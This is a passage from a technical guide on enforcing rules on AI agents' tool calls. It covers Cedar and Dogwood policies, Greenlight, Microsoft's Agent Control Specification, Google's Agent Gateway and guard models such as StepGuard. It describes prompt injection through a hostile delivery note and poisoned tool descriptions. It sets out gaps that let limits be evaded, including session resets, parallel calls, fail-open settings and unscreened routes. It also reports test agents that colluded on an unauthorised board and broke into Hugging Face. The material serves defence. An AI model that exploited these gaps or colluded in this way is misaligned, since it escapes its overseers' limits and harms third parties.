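2. The gateway holds the call and describes it to Cedar under four headings. The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, the resource is the thing the caller wants to use (here, the gateway), and the context contains the arguments of the call.
3. Cedar compares the call with every rule in the policy engine, which is the collection of rules attached to that gateway. A "permit" rule allows the calls that match it, and a "forbid" rule blocks them.
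4. If any forbid rule matches, the gateway denies the call, even if a permit rule matches too. If only permit rules match, it forwards the call to the tool. If no rule matches, it denies the call.
5. The gateway logs the decision.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* includes a sample refund rule. Adapted for the shop, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
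  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 200 &&
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The first three conditions select authenticated callers, the refund tool and the shop's gateway. The "when" part requires an amount below 200 and a token that gives the caller's role as "refund-agent". The two calls from the start of this section now get different answers:

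| | Complaints agent | Product agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | issue_refund |
| Amount in the call | 150 | 150 |
| Role in the token | refund-agent | product-agent |
| Is the amount below 200? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the role match? | Yes | No |
| Result | The permit rule matches, so the gateway forwards the call | No permit rule matches, so the gateway denies the call |

The gateway denies refunds by the product agent because no rule allows them, so nobody had to write a rule against them. It also denies the $900 refund for a $40 kettle, even when the complaints agent requests it. The gateway denies calls by default once an administrator has attached a policy engine to it. The administrator can also choose a mode that only logs decisions, to see what a new rule would block before enforcing it.

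The gateway can also hide the refund tool from the product agent. When an agent requests a list of available tools, Cedar evaluates the rules using the facts it already has, such as the role. If the rules would deny the call for every possible amount, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. This also keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls that would fail.

AWS designed Cedar without loops or stored state, so an evaluation always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input. The same request always gets the same decision. Because Cedar stores no state, the rule applies to each call separately and would allow ten refunds of $150 in a row. AWS has added another language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier actions.

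### Where the facts in a rule come from

The gateway reads the role from a signed token, so the model can't invent or alter it. The model writes the amount itself, but the gateway can still enforce a limit on it because the tool pays the amount in the call. If the model writes 900, the gateway denies the call, and if the model writes 150, the tool pays 150.

A rule is less reliable when it depends on a fact about the world that the model supplies. One of AWS's sample rules forbids a refund more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the tool call. If a customer convinces the agent that he bought a two-year-old kettle last week, the model may put last week's date in the call. Cedar then evaluates the rule correctly using a false date, and the refund goes through. A rule that compares the refund with the price of the kettle would have the same weakness if the model supplied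 the price.

The shop can close this gap by having the refund tool look up the order in its own database. AWS acknowledges that checks in a tool's code are fairly robust, but objects mainly that they are hard to audit when spread across many tools. A security team can read one set of rules at the gateway much more easily than the code of forty tools. But the gateway doesn't have the order history, so the tool should enforce the 90-day limit, or at least give the gateway the date it needs to do so.

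A rule also depends on the agent having its own identity. If the complaints agent uses an employee's login, the rule can't distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's, and the agent may inherit permissions it doesn't need. In December 2026 AWS announced "IAM for Agents", which gives each agent an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically (Inside IT, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*).

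### Finding mistakes in the rules

An administrator can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks the translation in two stages. The first generates a formal description of the available tools and verifies that the rule refers to real tools and arguments. The second, Cedar Analysis, turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. Any errors it finds go back to the model to help it correct the rule.

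AWS gives several examples of what the analysis can detect:

- A rule requires a customer to be in the "Gold" tier and also in the "Platinum" tier. Nobody can be in both, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
- A rule allows a bulk discount if the order contains at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. This permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since a forbid rule wins, the permit rule has no effect.

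The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, the original rule never allows a bulk discount on limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The edited rule is more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis reports this before the change takes effect, which helps an administrator review an edit to one of several hundred rules.

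All of these are faults in the logic. If the administrator wanted a refund limit of $20 and typed 200, the analysis would not flag the mistake, because the rule is consistent, refers to a real tool and allows some calls but not others.

### Reading the text of a permitted call

A permission rule can miss content that a text filter could catch. If the complaints agent may email customers, for example, a rule can check the agent's role and the recipient, but the message may still contain another customer's address or an insult. The cloud platforms have therefore added content checks to tool calls, though they differ in how these checks relate to the permission check.

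Amazon combined the two on 17 June 2026. According to Ishikawa (2026), in *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway can now run Bedrock Guardrails on tool inputs and on the outputs of authorised actions, and block prompt injections, harmful content and sensitive data. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a Dogwood policy can use a guardrail's score as a condition. The shop could permit a refund if the role is right, the amount is below 200 and the score for a prompt attack is low. The policy engine applies this rule exactly, but the score is a classifier's estimate and may miss an attack. The role and amount conditions still apply when it does, so even a successful prompt injection can't get more than $200 out of a single call.

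Microsoft Foundry's preview scans of tool calls and tool responses look for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, none of which appears in the refund call. Of the listed risks, Task Adherence is the closest to a permission check. Administrators also need to check that an agent supports each control. Groundedness, for example, is available for models but not for agents, so Foundry doesn't run it on an agent even if an administrator adds it to the agent's guardrail.

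Google checks whether an agent may use a tool separately from the content of the message. *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a Google tutorial, sets up a mortgage agent with access to documents, email and income verification. The first step, REQUEST_AUTHZ, runs once per request and reads only the headers, which give the request's source and destination. In this step, Google's identity service checks whether the agent may use the server that offers the tool. The second step, CONTENT_AUTHZ, passes the body of the message to Model Armor.

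In that setup, neither step checks a refund against a limit, because the first doesn't read the amount and Model Armor reads it but has no rule about it. The shop would have to put the $200 limit in the refund tool or in another service that the gateway calls.

The tutorial's settings are also too lenient to copy into a real system. Both steps "fail open": if the identity service or Model Armor doesn't respond within a second, the gateway lets the request through. The sample configuration starts the identity check in dry-run mode, which is for trying out permissions before enforcing them. Failing open may be acceptable for a content check if it is only one of several filters, but a permission check that fails open can let a payment through without enforcing the agent's limits when part of the system is already failing.

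### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A gateway checks the calls that pass through it, but a company might also want to apply rules at other points in an agent's run. Microsoft has published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) for this purpose, an open standard with software that implements it. ACS defines eight points in a run at which the harness can request a policy decision.

| Interception point | What the policy can inspect | Possible use in the shop |
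|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | The configuration and environment | Refuse to start an agent with the wrong tools |
| Input | The user's message | Screen an abusive complaint |
| Before a model call | Everything the harness is about to send to the model | Remove a card number from an earlier message |
| After a model call | The model's response | Catch a promise the shop can't keep |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Deny a refund of $900 |
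| After a tool call | The tool's output | Catch the hostile delivery note |
| Output | The final answer | Mask another customer's address |
| Agent shutdown | The state at the end of the session | Record the run for an audit |

Microsoft argues that each existing tool solves only part of the problem. A classifier often receives an isolated piece of text, with no information about which tool is about to run. A permission language such as Cedar can give an exact answer, but it doesn't represent an agent's loop, so someone still has to decide when to query it and which facts to supply. Most agent frameworks have their own places to insert checks, so a company that uses three frameworks must write the same rule three times.

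ACS uses a manifest, a file that specifies which policy applies at which point. When the harness reaches one of these points, it sends ACS a snapshot that can include the user's role, the conversation and any approvals. ACS can call classifiers or other services and add their findings. It then passes everything to the policy in a standard format. The policy returns one of four verdicts (allow, warn, deny or escalate), which the harness applies.

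Microsoft's example is an email agent that may write only to colleagues. The manifest describes the email tool as internal and sets a policy to run before a tool call. The policy checks the recipient and denies any email to an address outside the company, even if the message is harmless. Programs in Python and in Node, which runs JavaScript, load the same manifest and get the same result.

The design relies heavily on the harness to supply the facts and carry out the verdict. If the snapshot leaves out the user's role, the policy can't use it. If a developer forgets to call ACS before a refund, nothing stops the refund. AWS's gateway is stronger here because it enforces the decision outside the agent's program, but ACS can check more, including the text that goes to the model. The shop could use ACS for the delivery note and the gateway for the refund limit. ACS specifies that the action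 is blocked when a policy or classifier fails. The standard is still new, and the manifest in Microsoft's example has a beta version number.

### AWS Greenlight and what a proof covers

To use any of these systems, a company first has to turn its practices into rules. AWS Greenlight, announced on 1 December 2026, is meant to help with this. It is in preview, and AWS had published no prices at launch, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*.

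*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Greenlight helps a company set rules for an agent's tool calls. A language model drafts the rules from material the company selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then applies automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of assumptions. It flags rules that contradict each other and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change to the rules, the company's team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to an open-source sandbox called Strands Box, which checks each call outside the harness, where the agent can't change the rules. Greenlight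 can later propose updates based on the agent's recent activity, which the team must also approve.

Ordinary testing covers the cases that somebody thought of. Automated reasoning covers every case in the model of the system, including combinations of calls that no tester would try. What it proves has roughly this form:

$$\forall k \in K:\ \text{allowed}(k) \Rightarrow \text{compliant}(k)$$

Here $K$ is the set of all actions, or sequences of actions, in the model of the system, and an action is "compliant" if it satisfies the written requirement. If the statement is false, the service returns a counterexample, such as a particular refund that the rules would allow but the requirement forbids. If it is true, that requirement needs no further testing within the model.

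The guarantee is strong, but both parts of the formula depend on people. The model of the system can be wrong. If the refund tool accepts several currencies and the model treats every amount as dollars, a refund of 199 pounds passes a limit that its author meant as $200. The requirement can also miss what the owner cares about. Suppose the shop proves that its agent never refunds $200 or more in one call. If the agent can also issue gift cards, the proof still holds when it gives a customer $5,000 in gift cards, because nobody wrote a requirement that covers them.

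AWS's representatives describe this guarantee differently. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That is a fair description of how the system applies a finished rule, but it is too strong for the whole process, because a language model interprets the company's documents before any logic applies. Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that a proof holds only for the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS had already attached a similar caveat to its older Automated Reasoning checks on a model's answers, stating that the quality of the results "depends on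 how well a policy is defined".

Bice's example of a rule, that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded, shows how much the definition matters. To enforce the rule, someone has to define "stranded" in terms of tool calls. One version forbids the agent to cancel a booking unless it has already made another. Under that version, a passenger with a new seat in three days' time is not stranded. A 24-hour limit would help her, but during a snowstorm it might stop the agent from giving anyone the first available seat. Automated reasoning can show that each version holds for every modelled sequence of calls, but it can't determine which version the airline should adopt.

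Rules drafted from logs need careful review. If the shop's staff have been approving refunds without checking the customer's identity, the logs contain hundreds of such refunds, and a model may treat them as the shop's policy. The person approving the draft may also be reading a simplified version. DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight presents its suggestions in everyday language and produces the technical rules in the background, where developers can inspect them. A reviewer who reads only the everyday version can miss a mistake in the technical rules. Testing the draft on recorded calls helps, because a manager who can't read Dogwood will still notice if the new rule would have blocked ordinary refunds.

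According to Computertrends, Amazon's announcement describes creating rules in minutes or hours. Bice declined to give a general estimate of how long it takes to convert a company's policies, because legal, finance and other departments may have conflicting requirements. The shop's legal team might want an identity check before every refund, while the sales team wants instant refunds for regular customers. Greenlight can show that the two rules conflict, but someone at the shop has to choose between them.

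## Judging a series of actions

A refund limit that every department accepts can still let an agent give away far too much money. Suppose the shop's complaints agent may refund any amount below $200. A customer reports a broken kettle and receives $190, then does the same with a toaster and a blender. The gateway allows every refund because each one is below the limit.

The argument about identical calls from two agents applies here too, with the history of the run in place of the caller. Let $h$ be everything that happened before the next action $a$, and $d(h,a)$ the right decision. A stateless policy judges each request alone, so its answer depends only on $a$. If $d(h_1,a)$ is "allow" and $d(h_2,a)$ is "block", that answer is wrong in one of the two runs. Knowing the caller's role doesn't help, because the same agent makes the same call in both. The shop needs a stateful policy, which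 also takes earlier requests into account. Such a policy doesn't always need the whole history. For the refunds, the total so far is enough.

Suppose the shop adds a limit of $500 per session, where a session is one conversation with a customer.

| Refund | Amount | Limit of $200 per refund | Total including this refund | Limit of $500 per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | $190 | Allow | $190 | Allow |
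| Toaster | $190 | Allow | $380 | Allow |
| Blender | $190 | Allow | $570 | Block |

If a refund call contains only an account number and an amount, the refund calls for the kettle and the blender are identical, and only the session limit treats them differently.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes similar cases. One agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, and nothing checks the total against the budget. Another looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number.

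The shop's refund tool could keep the total of refunds in its own database. But it has no record of whether the agent verified the customer's identity earlier with another tool. The gateway has a record of both calls if they passed through it.

### A running total in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, its open-source language for rules about sequences of actions, in August 2026 and supports it in AgentCore. Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so customers can keep their existing rules. Dogwood adds a clause that begins with "when temporal" and refers to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter checks this clause against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request, which Cedar then evaluates as usual.

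AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event. A "request" event contains the arguments of a tool call, a "response" event also contains what the tool returned, and an "error" event marks a call that the policy denied or the tool could not complete. Adapted from AWS's example of a budget for bank transfers, the shop's session limit looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools__issue_refund",
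  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (step: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools__issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: refund
        } && tp(step)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 500
};
```

The line with "formerly within 24h" selects the session's refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the one the gateway is deciding on. The rule adds up their amounts and forbids the call if the total is above 500. It can't allow anything by itself, so the shop also keeps its earlier rule, which lets the complaints agent issue refunds below $200.

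The shop could use the same language for several other limits:

- **Required order.** The agent may issue a refund only if an identity check for the same account succeeded within the last 15 minutes.
- **Number of attempts.** The agent may try no more than three refunds on one account within an hour.
- **Waiting time.** The agent may not issue a refund within a minute of completing the last one.
- **Single-use approval.** A manager's approval covers one large refund, and the next one needs a new approval.
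- **Matching values.** The agent may refund only an order that the lookup tool returned earlier in the session.

The rule about refunds after 90 days relied on an order date that the model supplied. The shop can fix this by requiring the order number and date in the refund call to match a single earlier response from the lookup tool. A customer may still convince the model that a two-year-old kettle is new, but the false date won't match the date in the response, so the gateway denies the refund. This works only if the lookup tool returns both values as separate fields and the shop's database is correct.

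### Mistakes that are easy to make

Rules about history are harder to write correctly than rules about one call, and AWS's own tutorial contains errors. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private bank's agent that must, among other things, have a recent market price before it trades and trade no more than $60,000 in a session. The tutorial has a separate permit rule for each requirement. But according to the feature's manual, AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood combines rules as Cedar does, so one matching permit rule is enough. A trade that breaks the $60,000 limit would therefore go through if the agent had just looked up a price. To enforce the limit, the bank would have to put all the conditions into one permit rule or write the limit as a forbid rule.

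Another rule in the tutorial is supposed to stop the agent from trading in the wrong client's portfolio. According to its description, the portfolio number in the trade must match one that the client's profile returned. The code compares the profile number in the two calls but not the portfolio number, so a trade in someone else's portfolio could pass. An administrator who copied these rules would think the agent was much more tightly controlled than it was.

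Agents that make several calls at once cause another kind of mistake. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a limit of $5,000. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero because no transfer has finished, and all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then denies the third transfer. A single-use approval has to rely on responses, because only a completed refund uses it up, so two large refunds sent together could probably both use the same approval. AWS tells developers to wait for a call's response before sending another call that depends on it.

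AWS's explanations also differ on whether a denied request counts towards a limit. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says it does. The manual says the engine records a denied action as an error, and it describes request events as belonging to "authorized" requests, which suggests that denied requests don't count. Suppose the gateway denies the $190 refund for the blender, and the customer then asks for $50 for a broken lamp. If the denied refund counts, the total is $620 and the gateway denies the lamp refund too. If it doesn't count, the total is $430 and the customer gets the $50. The shop can find out which is true by running the rule in log-only mode and sending a few test refunds.

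### Where the memory ends

The rule's memory covers one session. The application sends a session ID with each call, and the gateway combines it with the caller's identity, so two callers who use the same ID have separate histories. No condition can refer to events from more than 24 hours ago.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. Under the shop's limit, a customer can then get $380 in one chat and another $380 in the next. AWS warns that a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller", because a caller who chooses the session ID can reset the count. The shop's customers don't choose the ID, but they can still reset the count by starting a new chat.

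The shop can fix part of this by deriving the session ID from the customer's account, so that all of that customer's chats share one history and one limit. AWS says that no rewording of a rule can pool a limit across sessions, but this approach changes what counts as a session instead. According to the tutorial, one reason to keep sessions narrow is that the engine can handle only one authorisation request at a time in each session. A customer who claims $190 once a day would also never reach the limit, although the refunds would add up to $5,700 in 30 days. To enforce a limit over weeks, the shop needs to keep a total in its own database.

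Administrators can also erase the session history by accident. When someone adds or updates a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the active sessions, and the new sessions start with an empty history. If the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $400 at noon, a customer who received $380 in the morning can get another $380 in the afternoon.

AgentCore has a separate rate limiter that applies to each user across all the tools, models and agents behind a gateway. It limits requests, tokens and the time that connections stay open, in windows of a second or a minute. This can stop an agent that calls a failing tool all night, but the limiter doesn't add up dollar amounts, so it counts two refunds of $190 only as two requests.

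### How mature the tools are

AWS offers AgentCore's temporal rules in 16 of the 19 regions it lists. Each policy engine can hold up to 25 of these rules, each with at most three temporal operators. That is enough for the shop's refund agent, but a bank with hundreds of written procedures would have to choose which ones to enforce this way.

AWS says the open-source interpreter it released with Dogwood is for exploring and testing the language, and warns against using it to authorise actions in production. A company that wants to run Dogwood outside AgentCore has to supply much of the system itself, including trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a way to keep one customer's history from affecting decisions about another.

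AWS has since built a local engine. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes its use in AWS's sandbox for agents, which in October was a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors. The sandbox sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. But if the user gives the agent direct access to a file, the history doesn't record the agent reading it. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, acknowledges that the sandbox depends on a lot of complex code, in which "bugs could mean bypassed policy."

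Customers who use temporal rules also lose some of Cedar's formal guarantees. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools did not support temporal conditions when AWS released Dogwood, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Greenlight now applies automated reasoning to an agent's rules, but Pogorelec reports that AWS has not yet added support for multi-agent systems.

### What a rule about history leaves out

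Even a mature interpreter can only enforce what somebody has written down. AWS gives the example of a bank that wants its agents to act in the customer's best financial interest and use sound professional judgement. This requirement doesn't refer to any particular action or value, so AWS recommends putting it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations instead. Dogwood also has no calendar, so it can't express a ban on transfers at weekends and on bank holidays.

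Harms that nobody foresaw, like the earlier use of gift cards to get around the refund limit, are a bigger problem. The shop can add a rule after the first case, but it will already have lost the money.

Some foreseeable harms are also hard to separate from ordinary work. AWS describes a healthcare agent that, once it has read a patient's record, may not contact any outside service for the rest of the session. This prevents the agent from leaking the record, even after a prompt injection. The shop can't use such a rule, because its agent reads an account record and then emails the customer in almost every conversation. A check has to compare the email's text with what the agent has seen to tell a proper reply from one that contains another customer's address.

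### Models that read the trajectory

A model that reads the trajectory can make this comparison and flag harms that no rule covers. Most guard models can't yet do this well, because their developers trained them on chat. They usually judge whether the last message is harmful. In the shop, that message might be "Your refund is on its way", which looks fine even if the agent issued the refund because it followed an instruction in the hostile delivery note.

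*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of guard models that judge whether an agent did anything unsafe at any point in a run. They also classify where the danger came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. In the delivery note example, the source is hostile text in a tool response, the failure is a payment without confirmation, and the harm is financial. This is more useful to an administrator than the label "unsafe" because it points to a remedy, which in this case is to screen tool responses. The models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The laboratory also released ATBench, a set of test runs with about 2,157 tools and 4,486 turns.

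Judging a run after it has finished is too late to stop an action such as a refund. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model that can judge a completed run or check the next tool call before the agent executes it. Real unsafe runs are rare, so they used a language model to generate them. Each example starts with a run in which one step is unsafe. The system keeps everything before that step and writes two other continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it notices the danger and finishes the task safely. The system also writes a harmless run with the same tools, so that the trained model doesn't learn to treat a refund tool itself as a sign of danger.

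This design applies the argument from shared histories in reverse. The earlier steps are the same and only the next action differs, so the guard can't get the right answer from the context alone.

After training on 3,000 such examples, the guard blocked too many harmless actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct verdicts. They gave extra weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately at the time. The gap in accuracy between the two groups was 8 points with this weighting, compared with 13 points for the same training without it. Agents supervised by the guard completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their tasks, while the success rate of attacks rose by at most 0.3 points.

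The researchers compared StepGuard with other models on three tests that use completed runs and two that use single steps. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, average F1. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so a guard that rarely flags anything gets a low F1.

| Model | Developed for | Completed runs | Next step |
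|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Chat | 46.5% (15.7) | 77.6% (54.2) |
| Qwen3-Guard, 8B | Chat | 54.7% (19.1) | 75.6% (38.6) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General use | 70.5% (63.3) | 79.3% (69.2) |
| AgentDoG, 4B | Agent runs | 74.1% (77.8) | 52.5% (61.1) |
| TS-Guard, 7B | Agent steps | 71.5% (58.4) | 84.0% (79.9) |
| StepGuard, 4B | Both | 83.0% (83.3) | 84.8% (84.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 83.0% (84.4) | 81.3% (83.3) |

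The chat guards do very poorly on completed runs. LlamaGuard3-8B, the classifier in Cloudflare's proxy, judges fewer than half of them correctly. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of plainly harmful prompts in BELLS-O, but on ATBench its 8B version has an accuracy of 53.2% and an F1 of only 7.3. If F1 treats unsafe runs as the cases to find, as is usual, the 8B version correctly flagged about 2% of all the runs in the test. StepGuard correctly flagged about 36%. A general model half as large, with no training as a guard, also did much better than the chat guards, so their size is probably not the reason.

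The chat guards did well on one of the single-step tests, TS-Bench-Harm, in which users ask agents for something harmful. LlamaGuard3 reached 82.2% there, compared with StepGuard's 73.8%. The chat guards did much worse on TS-Bench-Dojo, which tests prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from a tool's data. Qwen3-Guard's F1 was zero, LlamaGuard3's was 26.1 and StepGuard's was 93.0. A company that already has a chat filter therefore has some protection against malicious users of its agents, but very little against prompt injections like the one in the delivery note.

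Skill at judging finished runs doesn't necessarily carry over to judging an agent's next action. AgentDoG correctly judged about 74% of completed runs but only about 52.5% of proposed actions. Its errors on proposed actions seem to have been mostly false positives, which would make it a poor choice for blocking calls, though it could still help someone review completed runs.

StepGuard's tie with GPT-5.4 on completed runs is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a 5.3-point lead on ATBench. StepGuard trails by almost 3 points on each of the other two tests. The researchers followed ATBench when choosing the tools and types of risk in their training data, so that test probably favours their model. The Shanghai laboratory also contributed to both guards and the benchmark. Still, a model small enough to run cheaply scored close to a frontier model on all three tests, which matters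 to a company that wants to check every step.

Zheng and colleagues also let StepGuard block actions while an agent was working. On two benchmarks with attacks, it reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell by only 2.8 percentage points. That is a good result for a filter, but more than a fifth of the attacks that would have worked still did, and an attacker can try again. The $500 limit still applies when a filter fails to recognise an attack.

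### When to call the judge

A judge that rereads the trajectory before every step is expensive. In the 40-step run priced earlier, rereading multiplied the amount of text by about 21. The shop can avoid most of that expense by calling the judge only before refunds and emails, since looking up an account rarely does harm. If the agent makes 40 calls and three of them are refunds or emails, the judge reads the trajectory three times instead of 40.

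The shop also has to decide what happens when the judge doesn't respond. If the shop lets every call through, an attacker can bypass the judge by overloading it. Blocking every call would prevent customers from even checking where their parcels are. A sensible compromise is to let lookups continue, hold refunds until a person approves them, and keep the gateway's fixed limits in force for both.

### Who has enough of the record

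A rule or a judge can use only the events that someone has recorded and passed to it. The shop has the most complete record of its own runs, even if the agent switches between models from different providers. That record includes what each customer bought, what the shop's tools returned and whether the money left the account, but nothing about other companies' runs. A model provider can compare thousands of accounts, but it sees only the traffic to its own models, and it often can't tell whether an action was legitimate or what it led to.

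Some misuse is visible only from the provider's side. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the operational work. The operators divided the campaign into small tasks that looked routine and claimed to be carrying out authorised security tests, so a filter that judged each request alone had little reason to block any of them. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. The company then spent about ten days working out the campaign's extent, banned the accounts and notified the victims.

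None of the victims could have identified the whole campaign from its own logs, because each saw only the part directed at itself. But the case also shows the risk of relying on providers. Anthropic found the campaign after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and the public account of how it was found comes from Anthropic itself. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no provider would have had any traffic to examine.

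A company that operates many agents can have the same difficulty within its own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. A judge that read one agent's trajectory might have flagged that agent's part in the attack, but someone had to compare trajectories to discover that hundreds of agents were working on the same target.

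OpenAI ran all these agents itself, so it was in a far better position to do this than a provider with paying customers. But according to its technical report on the incident, it did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July.

AgentCore's temporal rules would not have connected 1,200 separate runs either. If one agent calls another through AgentCore, in the same account and region, the request carries the session ID and the two share a history. Agents that the company starts separately have separate sessions. If forty complaints agents each start their own session for the same person, each can refund him $380 and stay within the shop's $500 limit, while together they refund 40 × $380 = $15,200. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules for several agents to Dogwood, including rules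 for handing over tasks. Connecting the actions of agents on different platforms is harder still. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that large companies will need to govern agents across several clouds as one environment, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

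## Which agents and data the platforms do not reach

Rules and histories at a gateway do nothing about an agent whose traffic never passes that gateway. A control's coverage is the share of relevant actions that go through its enforcement point. Let $q$ be the coverage and $r$ the share of harmful actions that the control stops when it gets to check them. If harmful actions are spread evenly over covered and uncovered routes, the control stops a share of

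$$q \times r$$

A filter that catches 95% of the harmful actions it checks, but covers only 60% of the shop's agents, stops 57% of harmful actions overall. Raising its detection rate to 99% increases that to about 59%, while extending the original filter to 80% of the agents increases it to 76%. The actual result can be worse than these figures, because an attacker, or an employee in a hurry, can choose an agent the filter doesn't cover.

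### The limits in the platforms' own documentation

AWS says its central guardrails cover "all model invocations with Amazon Bedrock". If a team at the shop calls OpenAI directly with its own key, the call bypasses Bedrock and its guardrails. An administrator should also check each route within Bedrock. The AWS News Blog lists four functions for testing enforcement: InvokeModel, Converse and a streaming version of each. Bedrock's Responses API isn't on that list, so a company whose agents use it should test it separately.

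An administrator can also have Bedrock reject any request that doesn't use a required guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes this as an access rule for the Invoke and Converse functions. For tool calls, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists five regions where guardrails were available at launch: Northern Virginia, London, Stockholm, Sydney and Tokyo.

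According to Microsoft's documentation in June 2026, agent guardrails apply only to agents developed in the Foundry Agent Service, not to other agents registered in Foundry's control plane. Suppose the shop builds its refund agent with an open-source framework, runs it on its own servers and registers it in Foundry. The agent appears in the administrator's list, but an agent guardrail can't check its tool calls. If the agent uses a text model that Microsoft sells, the model's guardrail still checks prompts and answers.

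Google's limits depend on the format of the message. Model Armor can screen an agent's outbound traffic through Agent Gateway, but according to Google Cloud's documentation from October 2026, it does so only for MCP, for services that follow OpenAI's format, and for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. Even within these formats, some messages pass unscreened:

| Format | Model Armor screens | Model Armor lets through unscreened |
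|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tool calls, their results and errors from running a tool | The list of available tools, resources, notifications, streamed messages |
| OpenAI's format | Ordinary requests and answers | Streamed requests and answers |
| A2A | Ordinary messages in version 1 | Streamed messages, older versions, messages in the gRPC format |

An MCP server's tool list includes a description of each tool, and the harness passes these descriptions to the model, so a malicious server can hide an instruction in one. Google's announcement *What's new in IAM* (Hemrajani) includes "tool poisoning" among the risks that Model Armor protects against. On this route, though, the poisoned description would arrive in the tool list, which Model Armor doesn't read.

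Agent Gateway sends inbound traffic to Model Armor for screening only when the agent is built with Google's Agent Development Kit and runs on its Agent Runtime. Google says the gateway does not send LangChain traffic, for example, to Model Armor. LangChain is a popular open-source framework.

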